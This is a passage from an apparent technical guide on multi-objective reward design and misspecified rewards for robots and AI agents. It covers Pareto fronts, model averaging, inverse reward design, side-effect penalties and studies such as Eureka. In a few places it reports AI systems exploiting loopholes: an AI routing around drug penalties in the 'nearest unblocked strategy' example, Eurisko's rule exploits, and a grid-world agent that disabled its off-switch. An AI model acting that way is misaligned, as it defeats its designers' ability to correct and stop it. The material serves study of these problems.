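If the weights add up to 1, the mixed site wins for any weight on copper between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside that range the rule selects one of the extremes, so the weights still express a priority. Roijers and colleagues' version also subtracts a small multiple of the total shortfall to break ties. Without this term, a plainly better site with 4 tonnes of copper and 7 of zinc would tie with the mixed site.

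Someone still has to choose the ideal point. If the company sets it at 20 tonnes of copper and 10 of zinc, the largest shortfalls become 10 for the copper site, 16 for the mixed site and 20 for the zinc site, so the copper site wins. Units matter here as much as they do in a weighted sum. It also matters whether the company applies the rule to averages or to single days. The coin toss has an average shortfall of only 5 on each metal, so it would beat the mixed site if the company used averages.

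Training with such a rule is also harder. Standard algorithms value an action by its immediate reward plus the reward still to come, leaving out what the agent has already collected. This is correct for a sum but wrong for a shortfall or a minimum. Roijers and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximize the smaller of its two totals and whose last action can earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings its smaller total to 7. If it has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings the smaller total to 5 instead of 4. Because the right action depends on past rewards, the designer has to add the running totals to the agent's state, which can enormously increase the number of states.

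Random events add another difficulty. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) tested several algorithms on a small simulated problem in which the best average result required a nonlinear rule. An agent that also used statistics from earlier episodes found the best policy more often than the standard method, but not in every run. A method that committed the agent to a longer course of action was reliable but did not scale to larger problems.

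### One policy for each setting of the weights

The simplest way to map the trade-offs is to train one policy for each setting of the weights. With two objectives and weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, this takes 11 training runs. Three objectives take 66 runs and four take 286. The 22 terms of the stair-climbing robot would take about 44 million.

Many of these runs would produce the same policy, so an adaptive search can skip most of them. Take the delivery robots from earlier, with a weight of 1 on collision-free trips and w on deliveries. The team first trains for each objective alone and gets policy A (10 deliveries an hour and 80 collision-free trips per hundred) and policy C (5 and 99). A and C have equal weighted totals at w = 3.8, so the team trains there next and finds policy B (8 and 95), which has a higher total than either at that weight. B ties with C at w ≈ 1.33 and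 with A at w = 7.5. Training at those two weights finds no policy with a higher total, which shows that no other policy can beat all three at any weight. Five runs are therefore enough to find every policy a weighted sum could select, as long as each run finds the best policy for its weights.

Hayes and colleagues describe other ways to save effort, such as starting each run from what an earlier one learned. Some algorithms instead learn a set of policies at once by storing several undominated results for every action in every state. When the guide appeared, these algorithms mostly worked only on problems with few enough states to list in a table, which excludes most robotics problems.

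### One policy that takes the weights as input

A neural network can also learn many trade-offs at once if it receives the weights along with its other inputs. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to balance following speed commands, stability and energy efficiency. During training, each of 4,096 simulated robots received a random set of weights that stayed fixed for a stretch of walking. The algorithm used those weights to score the robot's behavior, so the network learned to behave differently under different weights. A second network estimated the return on each objective separately, and the algorithm combined these estimates using the same weights. Every objective's weight was at least 0.1, because a robot that gets no reward for following commands may never learn to walk.

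An operator can change the weights without retraining. In simulation, Mousa and colleagues tested 100 weight settings, each on 1,024 robots for 20 seconds. They measured how closely each objective's score rose with its weight, on a scale where 1 means the two always rise together. The average over the three objectives was 0.84.

They then ran the policy on a physical robot, replaying the same recorded commands under four weight settings. The balanced setting weighted all objectives equally, and each of the other three put 0.8 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others. Lower values are better in every column.

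| Setting | Velocity error (m/s) | Position error (m) | Energy (J/m) | Peak tilt (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.444 | 0.534 | 124.6 | 0.196 |
| Efficiency | 0.444 | 0.624 | 102.3 | 0.187 |
| Stability | 0.428 | 0.538 | 132.4 | 0.158 |
| Tracking | 0.493 | 0.405 | 169.6 | 0.281 |

Each setting improved the expected measure. The tracking setting reduced position error by 24% but used 36% more energy than the balanced setting. These figures come from means of only five trials per setting, and the researchers don't claim statistical significance.

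Training one network to handle many weightings of the objectives did not seem to make the robot worse. The single policy scored higher than separately trained specialists on tracking (20.1 against 17.8) and efficiency (−2.2 against −2.9), but lower on stability (−2.2 against −1.9). It fell in 8.4% of tests, against 12.6% for the specialists. A set of four policies from another method fell in 26.6%, but those policies had split one training budget four ways, so their falls may partly reflect short training. Mousa and colleagues suggest that practice under varied weights makes the robot more robust, though they haven't tested this directly.

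Leng and colleagues applied the same idea to a humanoid robot. They commanded it to walk forward while a simulated force of 10 to 30 newtons pulled it back, and tried 21 settings of the weights. Across these settings, the robot's behavior changed smoothly from following the command to giving way to the pull, and it never fell. Changing the weights in the middle of a walk also changed its behavior.

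Both robots are still trained on a weighted sum, so its limits still apply. Mousa and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not recover policies where the Pareto front dents inward.

### Averaging language models

Training a large language model for many weight settings is expensive. *Rewarded Soups* (Ramé and colleagues, 2023) proposed a cheaper method. The developer makes one copy of a pretrained model for each reward, such as helpfulness or brevity, and tunes each copy on its own reward alone. The developer then averages the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behavior:

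$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{brief}}$$

Changing the averaging coefficient λ gives a new model without further training, so two training runs replace the 11 that a grid would need. With three objectives, three runs replace 66. Averaging works because the copies start from the same model and tuning changes them only a little. Two networks trained from different random starting points usually can't be averaged. The original experiments included text summaries, chat assistants, image captions and simulated walking.

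Averaging two models' parameters can produce a compromise within a single answer, whereas tossing a coin between the models gives either a helpful answer or a brief one. The coin toss's average scores lie exactly halfway between the two models' scores, but the averaged model's scores may be better or worse than that, so the developer has to test it. A copy tuned only for brevity may also have lost some helpfulness that averaging can't restore. *Bone Soup* (2025) addresses this by tuning each copy on a mixture of the rewards before averaging.

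### Measuring a front

Researchers comparing these methods most often use hypervolume to judge whether one set of policies is better than another. They pick a reference point that is worse than every policy and measure the region between that point and the front, which is an area when there are two objectives.

For the delivery robots, take a reference point of 0 deliveries and 70 safe trips. Policy C covers a rectangle 5 wide and 29 high. B extends the region by a strip 3 wide and 25 high, and A by a strip 2 wide and 10 high. The total is

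$$5 \times 29 + 3 \times 25 + 2 \times 10 = 240$$

Without B, the area would be 195. Adding policy D to the full set would not change the area, because B dominates D. Hypervolume is therefore higher for sets that have good policies and cover a wide range of trade-offs.

The percentage gain depends on the reference point. B increases the area by 23% here, but by only 5% if the reference point is 0 deliveries and 0 safe trips. The percentage also depends on the range of each objective, so researchers usually rescale the objectives first.

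A large hypervolume doesn't guarantee usable policies. Mousa and colleagues trained one version of their robot without the three terms that encourage regular steps and a normal posture. Its hypervolume rose from 0.69 to 0.91, but its fall rate rose from 6.0% to 13.1%, and at high weights on efficiency it no longer walked properly. Like the parcel team's P4, a robot that hardly walks can save a lot of energy, which probably extended the front to include policies that were efficient but not useful.

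Hypervolume also doesn't measure how the policies relate to the weights. A robot could have a perfect front and still become less stable whenever an operator raised the weight on stability. Mousa and colleagues therefore also report how closely scores follow weights, and they argue that a team should consider both measures along with the fall rate.

### How the front grows with the number of objectives

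Adding objectives makes a front much harder to map, because fewer policies dominate one another. Suppose 1,000 policies have independent random scores for speed and safety, and rank them by speed. The fastest is on the front. The second fastest is on the front only if it is safer than the fastest, which has a chance of 1/2. The k-th fastest has to be the safest of the first k, which has a chance of 1/k. The expected size of the front is therefore

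$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1{1000} \approx 7.5$$

With a third objective, the k-th fastest policy is on the front if no faster policy dominates it on the other two. By the calculation above, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k of the k fastest policies are undominated on those two objectives. Each of the k policies is equally likely to be among them, so the k-th has a probability of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/k of being on the front. Adding these probabilities for all 1,000 policies gives an average of about 29 policies on the front. Repeating the argument gives the figures for more objectives.

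| Objectives | Expected number of undominated policies out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

With ten objectives, the Pareto front rules out fewer than a quarter of the policies, so it gives very little help to the person who has to choose one. Hayes and colleagues cite a study that considers even more objectives, about seventeen, in the purchase of a single tank.

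Real scores are not independent. The front shrinks when objectives favor the same behavior, as the parcel robot's three penalties do, and grows when they conflict. Mousa and colleagues tested 100 settings, and 67 gave undominated results, compared with about 14 expected from independent random scores on three objectives. The higher number is not surprising, because training had already steered these policies toward the front. Many of the 67 differed only slightly, however. When the researchers pruned nearly equal results, 37 remained at a tolerance of 1% and 14 at 3%.

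### Three objectives made from many terms

Robot designers keep the Pareto front small by grouping reward terms into a few objectives. Mousa and colleagues group eight of their 11 terms into three objectives: tracking (two terms), stability (three) and efficiency (three). The other three terms, for foot air time, even use of the feet and joint posture, have fixed weights that the operator can't change. This leaves three pairs of objectives to examine instead of 55 pairs of terms.

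Each group is still a sum of terms with hand-set weights. Efficiency combines penalties on torque, joint acceleration and abrupt changes in action. An operator who wants to save the battery and one who wants to protect the gears would both raise the weight on efficiency and get the same behavior. The balanced setting also reproduces the balance of a reward already tuned for walking. When the researchers made the stability and efficiency terms two to five times larger relative to tracking, the robot walked worse.

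A group's name can also be misleading. Both tracking terms reward accurate velocity, but on the physical robot the tracking setting had a larger velocity error than the balanced setting in all three types of test. During fast walking, the error rose from 0.44 to 0.75 meters per second, even though position error fell. Mousa and colleagues attribute this to more aggressive corrections that reduce drift over a longer distance. An operator who needs a steady speed would do better with the balanced setting.

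The front doesn't show conflicts with the fixed terms. Hypervolume rose when the researchers removed these terms, which suggests that the terms hold back the three visible objectives, as one would expect of terms that prevent falls. Leng and colleagues give their humanoid one objective for tracking and another for giving way to a push, and put everything else, including body height, energy and stability, into a third called regularization. They fix the weight of regularization at 1 for testing and plot only the other two objectives. A user can see how much worse a more compliant robot tracks, but not how much energy it uses.

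Showing the operator more objectives can create new problems. When Mousa and colleagues turned their three fixed terms into a fourth objective, the fall rate rose from 6.0% to 21.8%, and the correlation between weights and scores fell from 0.74 to 0.45. It is more practical to keep the groups for control and report every term separately for each policy, so that the person choosing can at least see what each group contains.

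A map can also show that a group is too broad. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traffic system with pollution as one objective. The planners find that one policy concentrates pollution around a school, so they split the objective in two, one for the whole city and one for sensitive places. They can notice the problem only because they examine the policies' results before choosing one, but they then have to train again.

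### Choosing a point on the front

The front does not rank policies A, B and C, so the delivery company still has to choose one. Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers should not make this kind of choice when it matters to other people. An engineer who writes a single reward for a reservoir is guessing both how the government would weigh floods against power and irrigation and how the agent will respond to the weights. With a set of finished policies, a local council or government can choose after hearing from farmers and people who live by the lake. The council may still fail to agree, since majority preferences can be circular.

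Some researchers have tried to automate the compromise by treating each objective as a separate agent and letting the agents vote or bargain. Hayes and colleagues reject this because objectives are not people. A vote among speed, safety and energy doesn't reflect how much anyone cares about each, and bargaining can end in a result that another policy beats on every objective.

Software can help people choose a policy without deciding for them. In one method, a person compares pairs of policies, and the software estimates their preferences from the answers. In another, called Q-steering, the user sets a target for the average results, and the software mixes policies to come as close to it as possible. The user can look at what is achievable and move the target. Because Q-steering mixes policies, it suits users who care about averages but not those who need every episode to be balanced.

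A weight-conditioned robot lets its operator choose the trade-off during operation. But in simulations by Mousa and colleagues, robots fell most often near the most extreme weights. Before handing over the controls, engineers would have to decide how far an operator may lower the weight on stability.

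## The case against adding terms by hand

Weighted sums, constraints and Pareto fronts cover only the objectives that someone has chosen to measure. A delivery company can map speed against safety in detail and still know nothing about noise if nobody recorded it. Critics of hand-written rewards argue that the reward will always omit something people care about. When an omission causes a fault, the designer adds a term for it, and then another omission causes the next fault. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts between people, which also leave things out, and urges researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a fundamental problem, not merely poor engineering.

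### Objectives without a term

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. The robot keeps increasing its reward for as long as it runs.

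Under these assumptions, if the robot settles in a final state, every attribute without a term is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that has a term, and get a higher reward, so it would not have settled yet. The parcel robot behaved this way when the team rewarded only the task. The winner, P1, scored 0 on energy saving, smoothness and low wear.

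The lowest possible value may be tolerable, so this result alone doesn't prove harm. The main theorem adds two conditions. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, the robot eventually makes the person worse off than at the start, whichever attributes the reward covers, and the loss is unlimited if the omitted attribute can fall without limit.

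Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each of these has a score, and the overall value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. In the table, the starting scores are invented, and no score can fall below 0.

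| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The reward rises throughout, but the overall value peaks at 20 and ends below its starting level. With equally weighted terms for all four attributes, the system would have stopped at 20. The theorem therefore also supports adding terms, because leaving out an objective that shares resources with the others gives it a weight of zero.

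Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revision can work. In one version of their model, the designer regularly rewrites the reward to cover the attributes for which a unit of resources adds the most and the least value, and the robot holds all other attributes constant. In the example, the designer might first reward revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5 and raise the overall value to 18. A second revision, rewarding engagement and well-being, would raise it to 20, the highest possible value.

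Correcting a reward step by step can therefore converge. But this proof assumes that the designer knows how much each attribute currently matters, and that the robot can leave unmeasured attributes alone. A robot that can't do this may still improve matters if its reward is revised regularly, provided it wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react. If it may waste resources, switching it off immediately is the only way to guarantee against a loss.

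### Paying for measured work

Economists had described a similar effect in human work thirty years earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a plan to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

Suppose a school can measure basic skills exactly but can't measure thinking skills, and teachers put some effort into both. The best bonus for a unit of effort on basic skills is

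$$\text{bonus} = B_1 - k\,B_2$$

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and k is the effort on thinking that a teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be 6. If thinking skills are worth 24, it should be −2, so the school shouldn't reward test results at all. But if teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, k is negative and the bonus should be larger than 10.

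In an extreme case, a customer hires a contractor to remodel a house and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. A job done without any care is worthless. If the contractor can shift attention freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed leads him to neglect care entirely, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work willingly and, on a fixed wage, will divide their attention as the customer asks.

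An agent trained from scratch has no such willingness, so a robot designer can't avoid the problem by giving a fixed reward. Language models are a partial exception because they learn many useful habits from text before reinforcement learning begins. A developer may sometimes do better to rely on those habits than to reward a poor measure of quality. OpenAI, for example, might have done better without its thumbs-up signal, which the company believes helped weaken its check on flattery.

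Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat constraints as a substitute for bonuses. An employer who can't measure a salesperson's work well can forbid them to earn commissions on competing products. This supports limiting measured activities that draw effort away from an unmeasured one, but the employer still has to know which activities those are.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Adding a missing term helps only if it covers the whole fault. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that in a complicated environment a new term often won't. In its example, an AI has the goal of making people happy. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would score higher, so its programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that. The AI then plans to use cocaine. When the programmers penalize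 every prohibited drug, it looks for a new one. After later patches, it plans to build a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do so, and then to run an advertising campaign to get people to take it voluntarily.

The loss bound from earlier helps explain why each new plan resembles the last. Suppose giving people heroin scores 1,000 on happiness and telling jokes scores 50. A penalty of 100 can lower the happiness score of the best plan by at most 100, so the new best plan still scores at least 900. If no other plan scores that high, the AI still gives people heroin and takes the penalty. A heavier penalty would rule heroin out, but the AI would then choose whichever remaining plan scored highest on the same happiness measure.

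The argument applies only when the AI searches for whatever best achieves its goal, there are too many options for anyone to list, and the programmers have no exact definition of what they want. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square works the same way. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so programmers don't need to keep adding patches to specify good play.

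Walking robots meet these preconditions only partly. Nobody can list all the ways to move twenty joints, but the joints stay the same from one revision to the next, so the designer may eventually fix all the serious faults. The argument is strongest when each new version of an agent can also do things the previous one couldn't.

A comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post that responds to the argument, quotes a real example. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament and found that damaged warships could trade places with others held back as fuel tenders. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow this down. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

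One reply to Arbital's article is that the reasoning is right, but probably no one would build a system that maximizes a goal subject to improvised penalties, because the design looks hopeless. Designers of walking robots do build such systems, though with much less at stake.

Arbital suggests listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not do. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* proposes that the agent learn the rule behind the patches. After being penalized for breaking white, blue and red vases, it should infer that it shouldn't break any vase. The post leaves open whether a few examples can teach rules about very different situations, and whether the agent might learn to manipulate the people who supply them.

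### Treating the written reward as evidence

To infer what a designer meant, an agent has to treat the written reward as a clue and not as the definition of its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned this idea into a method. They assume that designers choose rewards that lead to good behavior in the training environment. Write w for a candidate set of true weights, w̃ for the weights in the written reward, and φ̃ for the average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, when the robot follows the written reward in training. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write w̃ is then

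$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi})$$

where β is higher for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule combines this with a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the reward, to give a probability for every candidate w.

In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a robot trains on grass and dirt and later encounters lava. A reward that penalizes lava and one that rewards it would have produced the same behavior in training, so the robot remains uncertain about lava's value. It then samples several candidate rewards and chooses the route whose lowest score across them is highest. Suppose the candidates give lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, and crossing one square of lava saves 3 points of travel. The shortcut gains 3 points on average but loses 7 in the worst case, so the robot goes around.

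In simulation, robots using this method avoided lava more often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. They did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier trained without lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the same caution would make a robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions. The worst case depends on a reference point. The researchers compared several and got the best results with the average behavior from training, but they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

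Inverse reward design helps with objectives that never came up in training, but it is much less useful for a conflict that was already present there. If the parcel team submits the reward that produces P4, the method treats this as evidence that they want a robot that hardly moves, because it assumes they chose the reward for its results. Its simple model of designer error doesn't allow for systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how penalties add up. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and the original version considers only weighted sums. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the possible true rewards differ in form from the ones the designer can write, but it still needs a prior over them.

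### A separate reward for each environment

Designers who tune one reward for several environments often fix the behavior in one and spoil it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. They then treat each reward as evidence about one common reward and multiply the probabilities:

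$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}_1, \dots, \tilde{w}_N) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Here Mᵢ is the environment for which the designer wrote reward i. In a new environment, the robot plans with the average of the resulting distribution over weights.

In user studies, 30 people tuned rewards for grid worlds and 60 did so for a simulated robot arm near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both approaches. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret by 69.8% in environments the participants hadn't seen. Regret is the gap between the true reward the robot earns and the most it could have earned.

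The advantage of separate rewards depended on how many types of terrain appeared in each environment. In grid worlds with five types, separate rewards did better than a single reward when each environment contained three or four, but about the same when it contained two or all five. A walking robot probably resembles the case with all five, because its terms for speed, torque and smoothness apply almost everywhere. The time savings were also not significant with three, seven or nine environments, although regret was still lower.

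Ratner and colleagues showed participants a path generated by a hidden reward and asked them to reproduce it, so one true reward always existed and participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. A real designer might favor speed in the warehouse and distance from people in the hallway, with no single set of weights that suits both. The formula would then produce a compromise, and adding a second warehouse would probably shift it toward speed. The two goals would still conflict, but the number of environments of each kind would help determine the balance between them, and the designer might never notice.

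### Searching for environments where the reward fails

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, show the designer new environments during development. Their system keeps a set of candidate true rewards and looks for the environment in which the designer's next reward would reduce its uncertainty the most. For an environment M, it estimates

$$f(M) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{the designer's reward for } M)\big]$$

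where H, the entropy, measures how uncertain the system is about the weights. The designer sees how the robot would behave in the chosen environment and revises the reward, and the system updates its candidates.

They tested this with six reward terms on a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. It proposed, for example, a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash. Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Cars designed with the method broke fewer of seven driving criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, than cars designed with either alternative. Some of the failures the method found, including near misses, broke none of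 the seven.

The method can also handle a new term by measuring the new feature in the behavior that each earlier reward produced and recalculating the probabilities of all the weights. If the parcel team adds a term for wear, the wear on robots they accepted earlier becomes evidence about how much wear matters to them. This evidence could mislead, because they may have accepted P2 before anyone inspected its joints.

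Seeing a failure gives the designer a chance to notice the conflict behind it, which the other inference methods don't offer. But the designer still has to fix the reward by hand, and He and Dragan assume that some single reward works in every environment. The system also can't propose a hazard that its simulator doesn't contain. With 1,000 candidate rewards and 100 candidate environments, it has to solve 100,000 planning problems per round, and for a walking robot each could require a training run.

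### One general penalty on side effects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use one general penalty in place of many specific ones. They reason that harmful side effects, such as breaking equipment or spilling paint, tend to change how well an agent could pursue many other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most future reward it could earn from that function after taking action a in state s. It compares this with doing nothing for one step, written ∅:

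$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, and the agent could still earn 10 on one and 6 on the other if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck, would lower the 10 to 4. With λ at its default of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25. If an ordinary step changes the two values by a total of 0.3, its penalty is about 0.013, so even a detour of ten extra steps adds a smaller penalty than pushing the crate.

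If the penalty is based on comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back to reduce the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this. The penalty also counts increases in what the agent could achieve, because otherwise the agent could avoid being switched off without being penalized.

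Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. Five random auxiliary functions were enough to make the agent behave carefully. But the version that learned without a model of the world disabled its off-switch, because a one-step comparison missed most of the delayed effect of doing so.

The method also protects the designer's ability to revise a reward. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment, correcting its reward afterwards doesn't repair the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports the same idea, because a robot can't harm the omitted attributes if it holds them all constant. However, they expect this to remain hard to implement robustly.

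The general penalty still conflicts with the task, because doing nothing is never penalized. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the agent received 1 − λ for finishing. When λ was above 1, it never went to the goal, much as the parcel robot hardly moved under three modest penalties. In the crate world, side effects returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ, which is safer, and lowering it until the agent does its job. The designer then has only one weight to tune.

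*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on the method, describes λ as fixed for a given implementation, with larger values making the agent more conservative. The same λ therefore applies to both harmful changes and necessary ones. If a parcel robot's job includes cutting open sealed crates, its designer can reduce the penalty for cutting them only by lowering λ, which also reduces the penalty for every other side effect, or by writing an exception by hand.

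## What records of repeated revision show

In the available records, revising a reward usually raises the score the designer uses to choose among rewards, and most of the gain comes early. Behavior gets closer to what the designer wanted only to the extent that this score, or some other feedback, measures what the designer wanted. The records fall between the view of critics of hand-written rewards, who expect each revision to fix one fault and expose another, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which revision can converge if the designer knows what matters at each stage.

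### Thirty experts and a grid world

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. To see how well this works, they gave 30 experts, mostly doctoral students, a small task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

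The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct reward is the same as the score, 1 for the two states without hunger and 0 for the other two. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward, but 97% of the experts used a more complicated one. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried 4.1 different rewards on average before submitting one.

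Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. In at least one layout of the grid, the best policy for their reward scored worse than the best policy for the task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, but only 47% were correct when they were in opposite corners. At least 11 experts had therefore written a reward that worked in the easy layouts and failed in a hard one, which is the kind of error that inverse reward design assumes designers make.

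Most of the experts had already revised their rewards several times, so these figures show that a few revisions often weren't enough, even on a tiny grid. They don't show that the revisions made the rewards worse.

### Judging each step when the agent maximizes a sum

Booth and colleagues trace most of the invalid rewards to one habit. Asked to think aloud, 83% of the experts ranked the four states from best to worst and chose numbers to match. One of them arrived at this reward:

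| State | Expert's reward | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1 |

The best policy for this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though most people would pick the same best and worst states. The agent maximizes the total reward over an episode, and food and water can be nine steps apart on the smaller of the study's two grids. Suppose thirst returns exactly ten steps after a drink, which is the average. A trip to the food then earns 0.3 for each of the nine steps there, 1.0 for one step of eating, and −1.0 for each of the nine hungry and thirsty steps back, for a total of −5.3. Drinking at the water for the same 19 steps earns up to 5.7.

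Only about 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

The same habit can spoil a robot's reward, since a small bonus paid at every step can outweigh a large one paid once.

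### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Some experts also replaced a good reward with a worse one. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. An algorithm called DDQN earned about 138,000 points over 5,000 training episodes with a reward that one expert discarded, but only about 1,000 with the reward that expert submitted. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, because the experts had adjusted their rewards to the algorithm and settings each was using.

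The 68% probably makes the problem look more common than it is. An expert who tried four rewards had discarded three, which across three algorithms gave nine chances for a discarded reward to win. It had to win by 20,000 points, which is only four steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Food and water also moved each time the experts trained a new agent, so a revised reward could look better just because the new layout was easier.

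Larger computer experiments support the main point. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did over all of training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the agent, and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agents trained on one reward earned about 94,000 points with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99, a gap the researchers confirmed with 1,000 more training runs. Some of the disagreement between the rankings is probably noise, because each reward had only ten training runs per setting.

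When behavior improves after a revision, the new reward may simply suit the algorithm better. A designer may also add a term to correct a fault that changing the learning rate would have fixed, and the term will stay in the reward after the algorithm changes.

### When a language model revises the reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the trial and error of reward design. It gave the language model GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards. Eureka kept the reward whose trained policy scored highest on a fixed measure of the task. GPT-4 then received that reward, along with a record of how each term's value had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. After five rounds, Eureka's rewards beat the expert-written ones supplied with the simulators on 83% of 29 tasks.

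Eureka's progress curves show the best reward found so far, so they can't fall, and they would rise even if GPT-4 were only guessing. But Ma and colleagues also compared revision with generating the same total number of candidates as first attempts. Two rounds of 16 candidates did better than one round of 32, so on these tasks revising helped more than extra guesses did.

In Eureka, GPT-4 could change a number inside a term, rewrite the term's formula or add a new term. It did all three in a printed example about turning an object by hand, where the new term was a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As written, the penalty subtracts nearly 0.2 points just above a speed of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 1.5, so it hardly discourages the fastest spinning. Eureka selects rewards by the task score alone, so it can keep a term whose effect contradicts its name as long as the score goes up.

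A fixed score can also miss things that people care about. In another test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to correct, and GPT-4 used those comments to revise the reward. The new policy ran a little slower but more steadily. A large majority of 20 people preferred it to the policy from Eureka's highest-scoring reward.

### Six methods under the same conditions

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared Eureka with five later methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

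| Method | Main difference from Eureka |
|---|---|
| REvolve | Keeps several groups of rewards and combines good ones instead of refining a single winner |
| RF-Agent | Arranges rewards in a search tree and can return to an earlier branch |
| R* | Moves terms from one reward to another and refits their numbers |
| CARD | Writes one reward per round and can reject it before training |
| Reward Design Agent (RDA) | Uses a model's ratings of images from each attempt instead of the task score |

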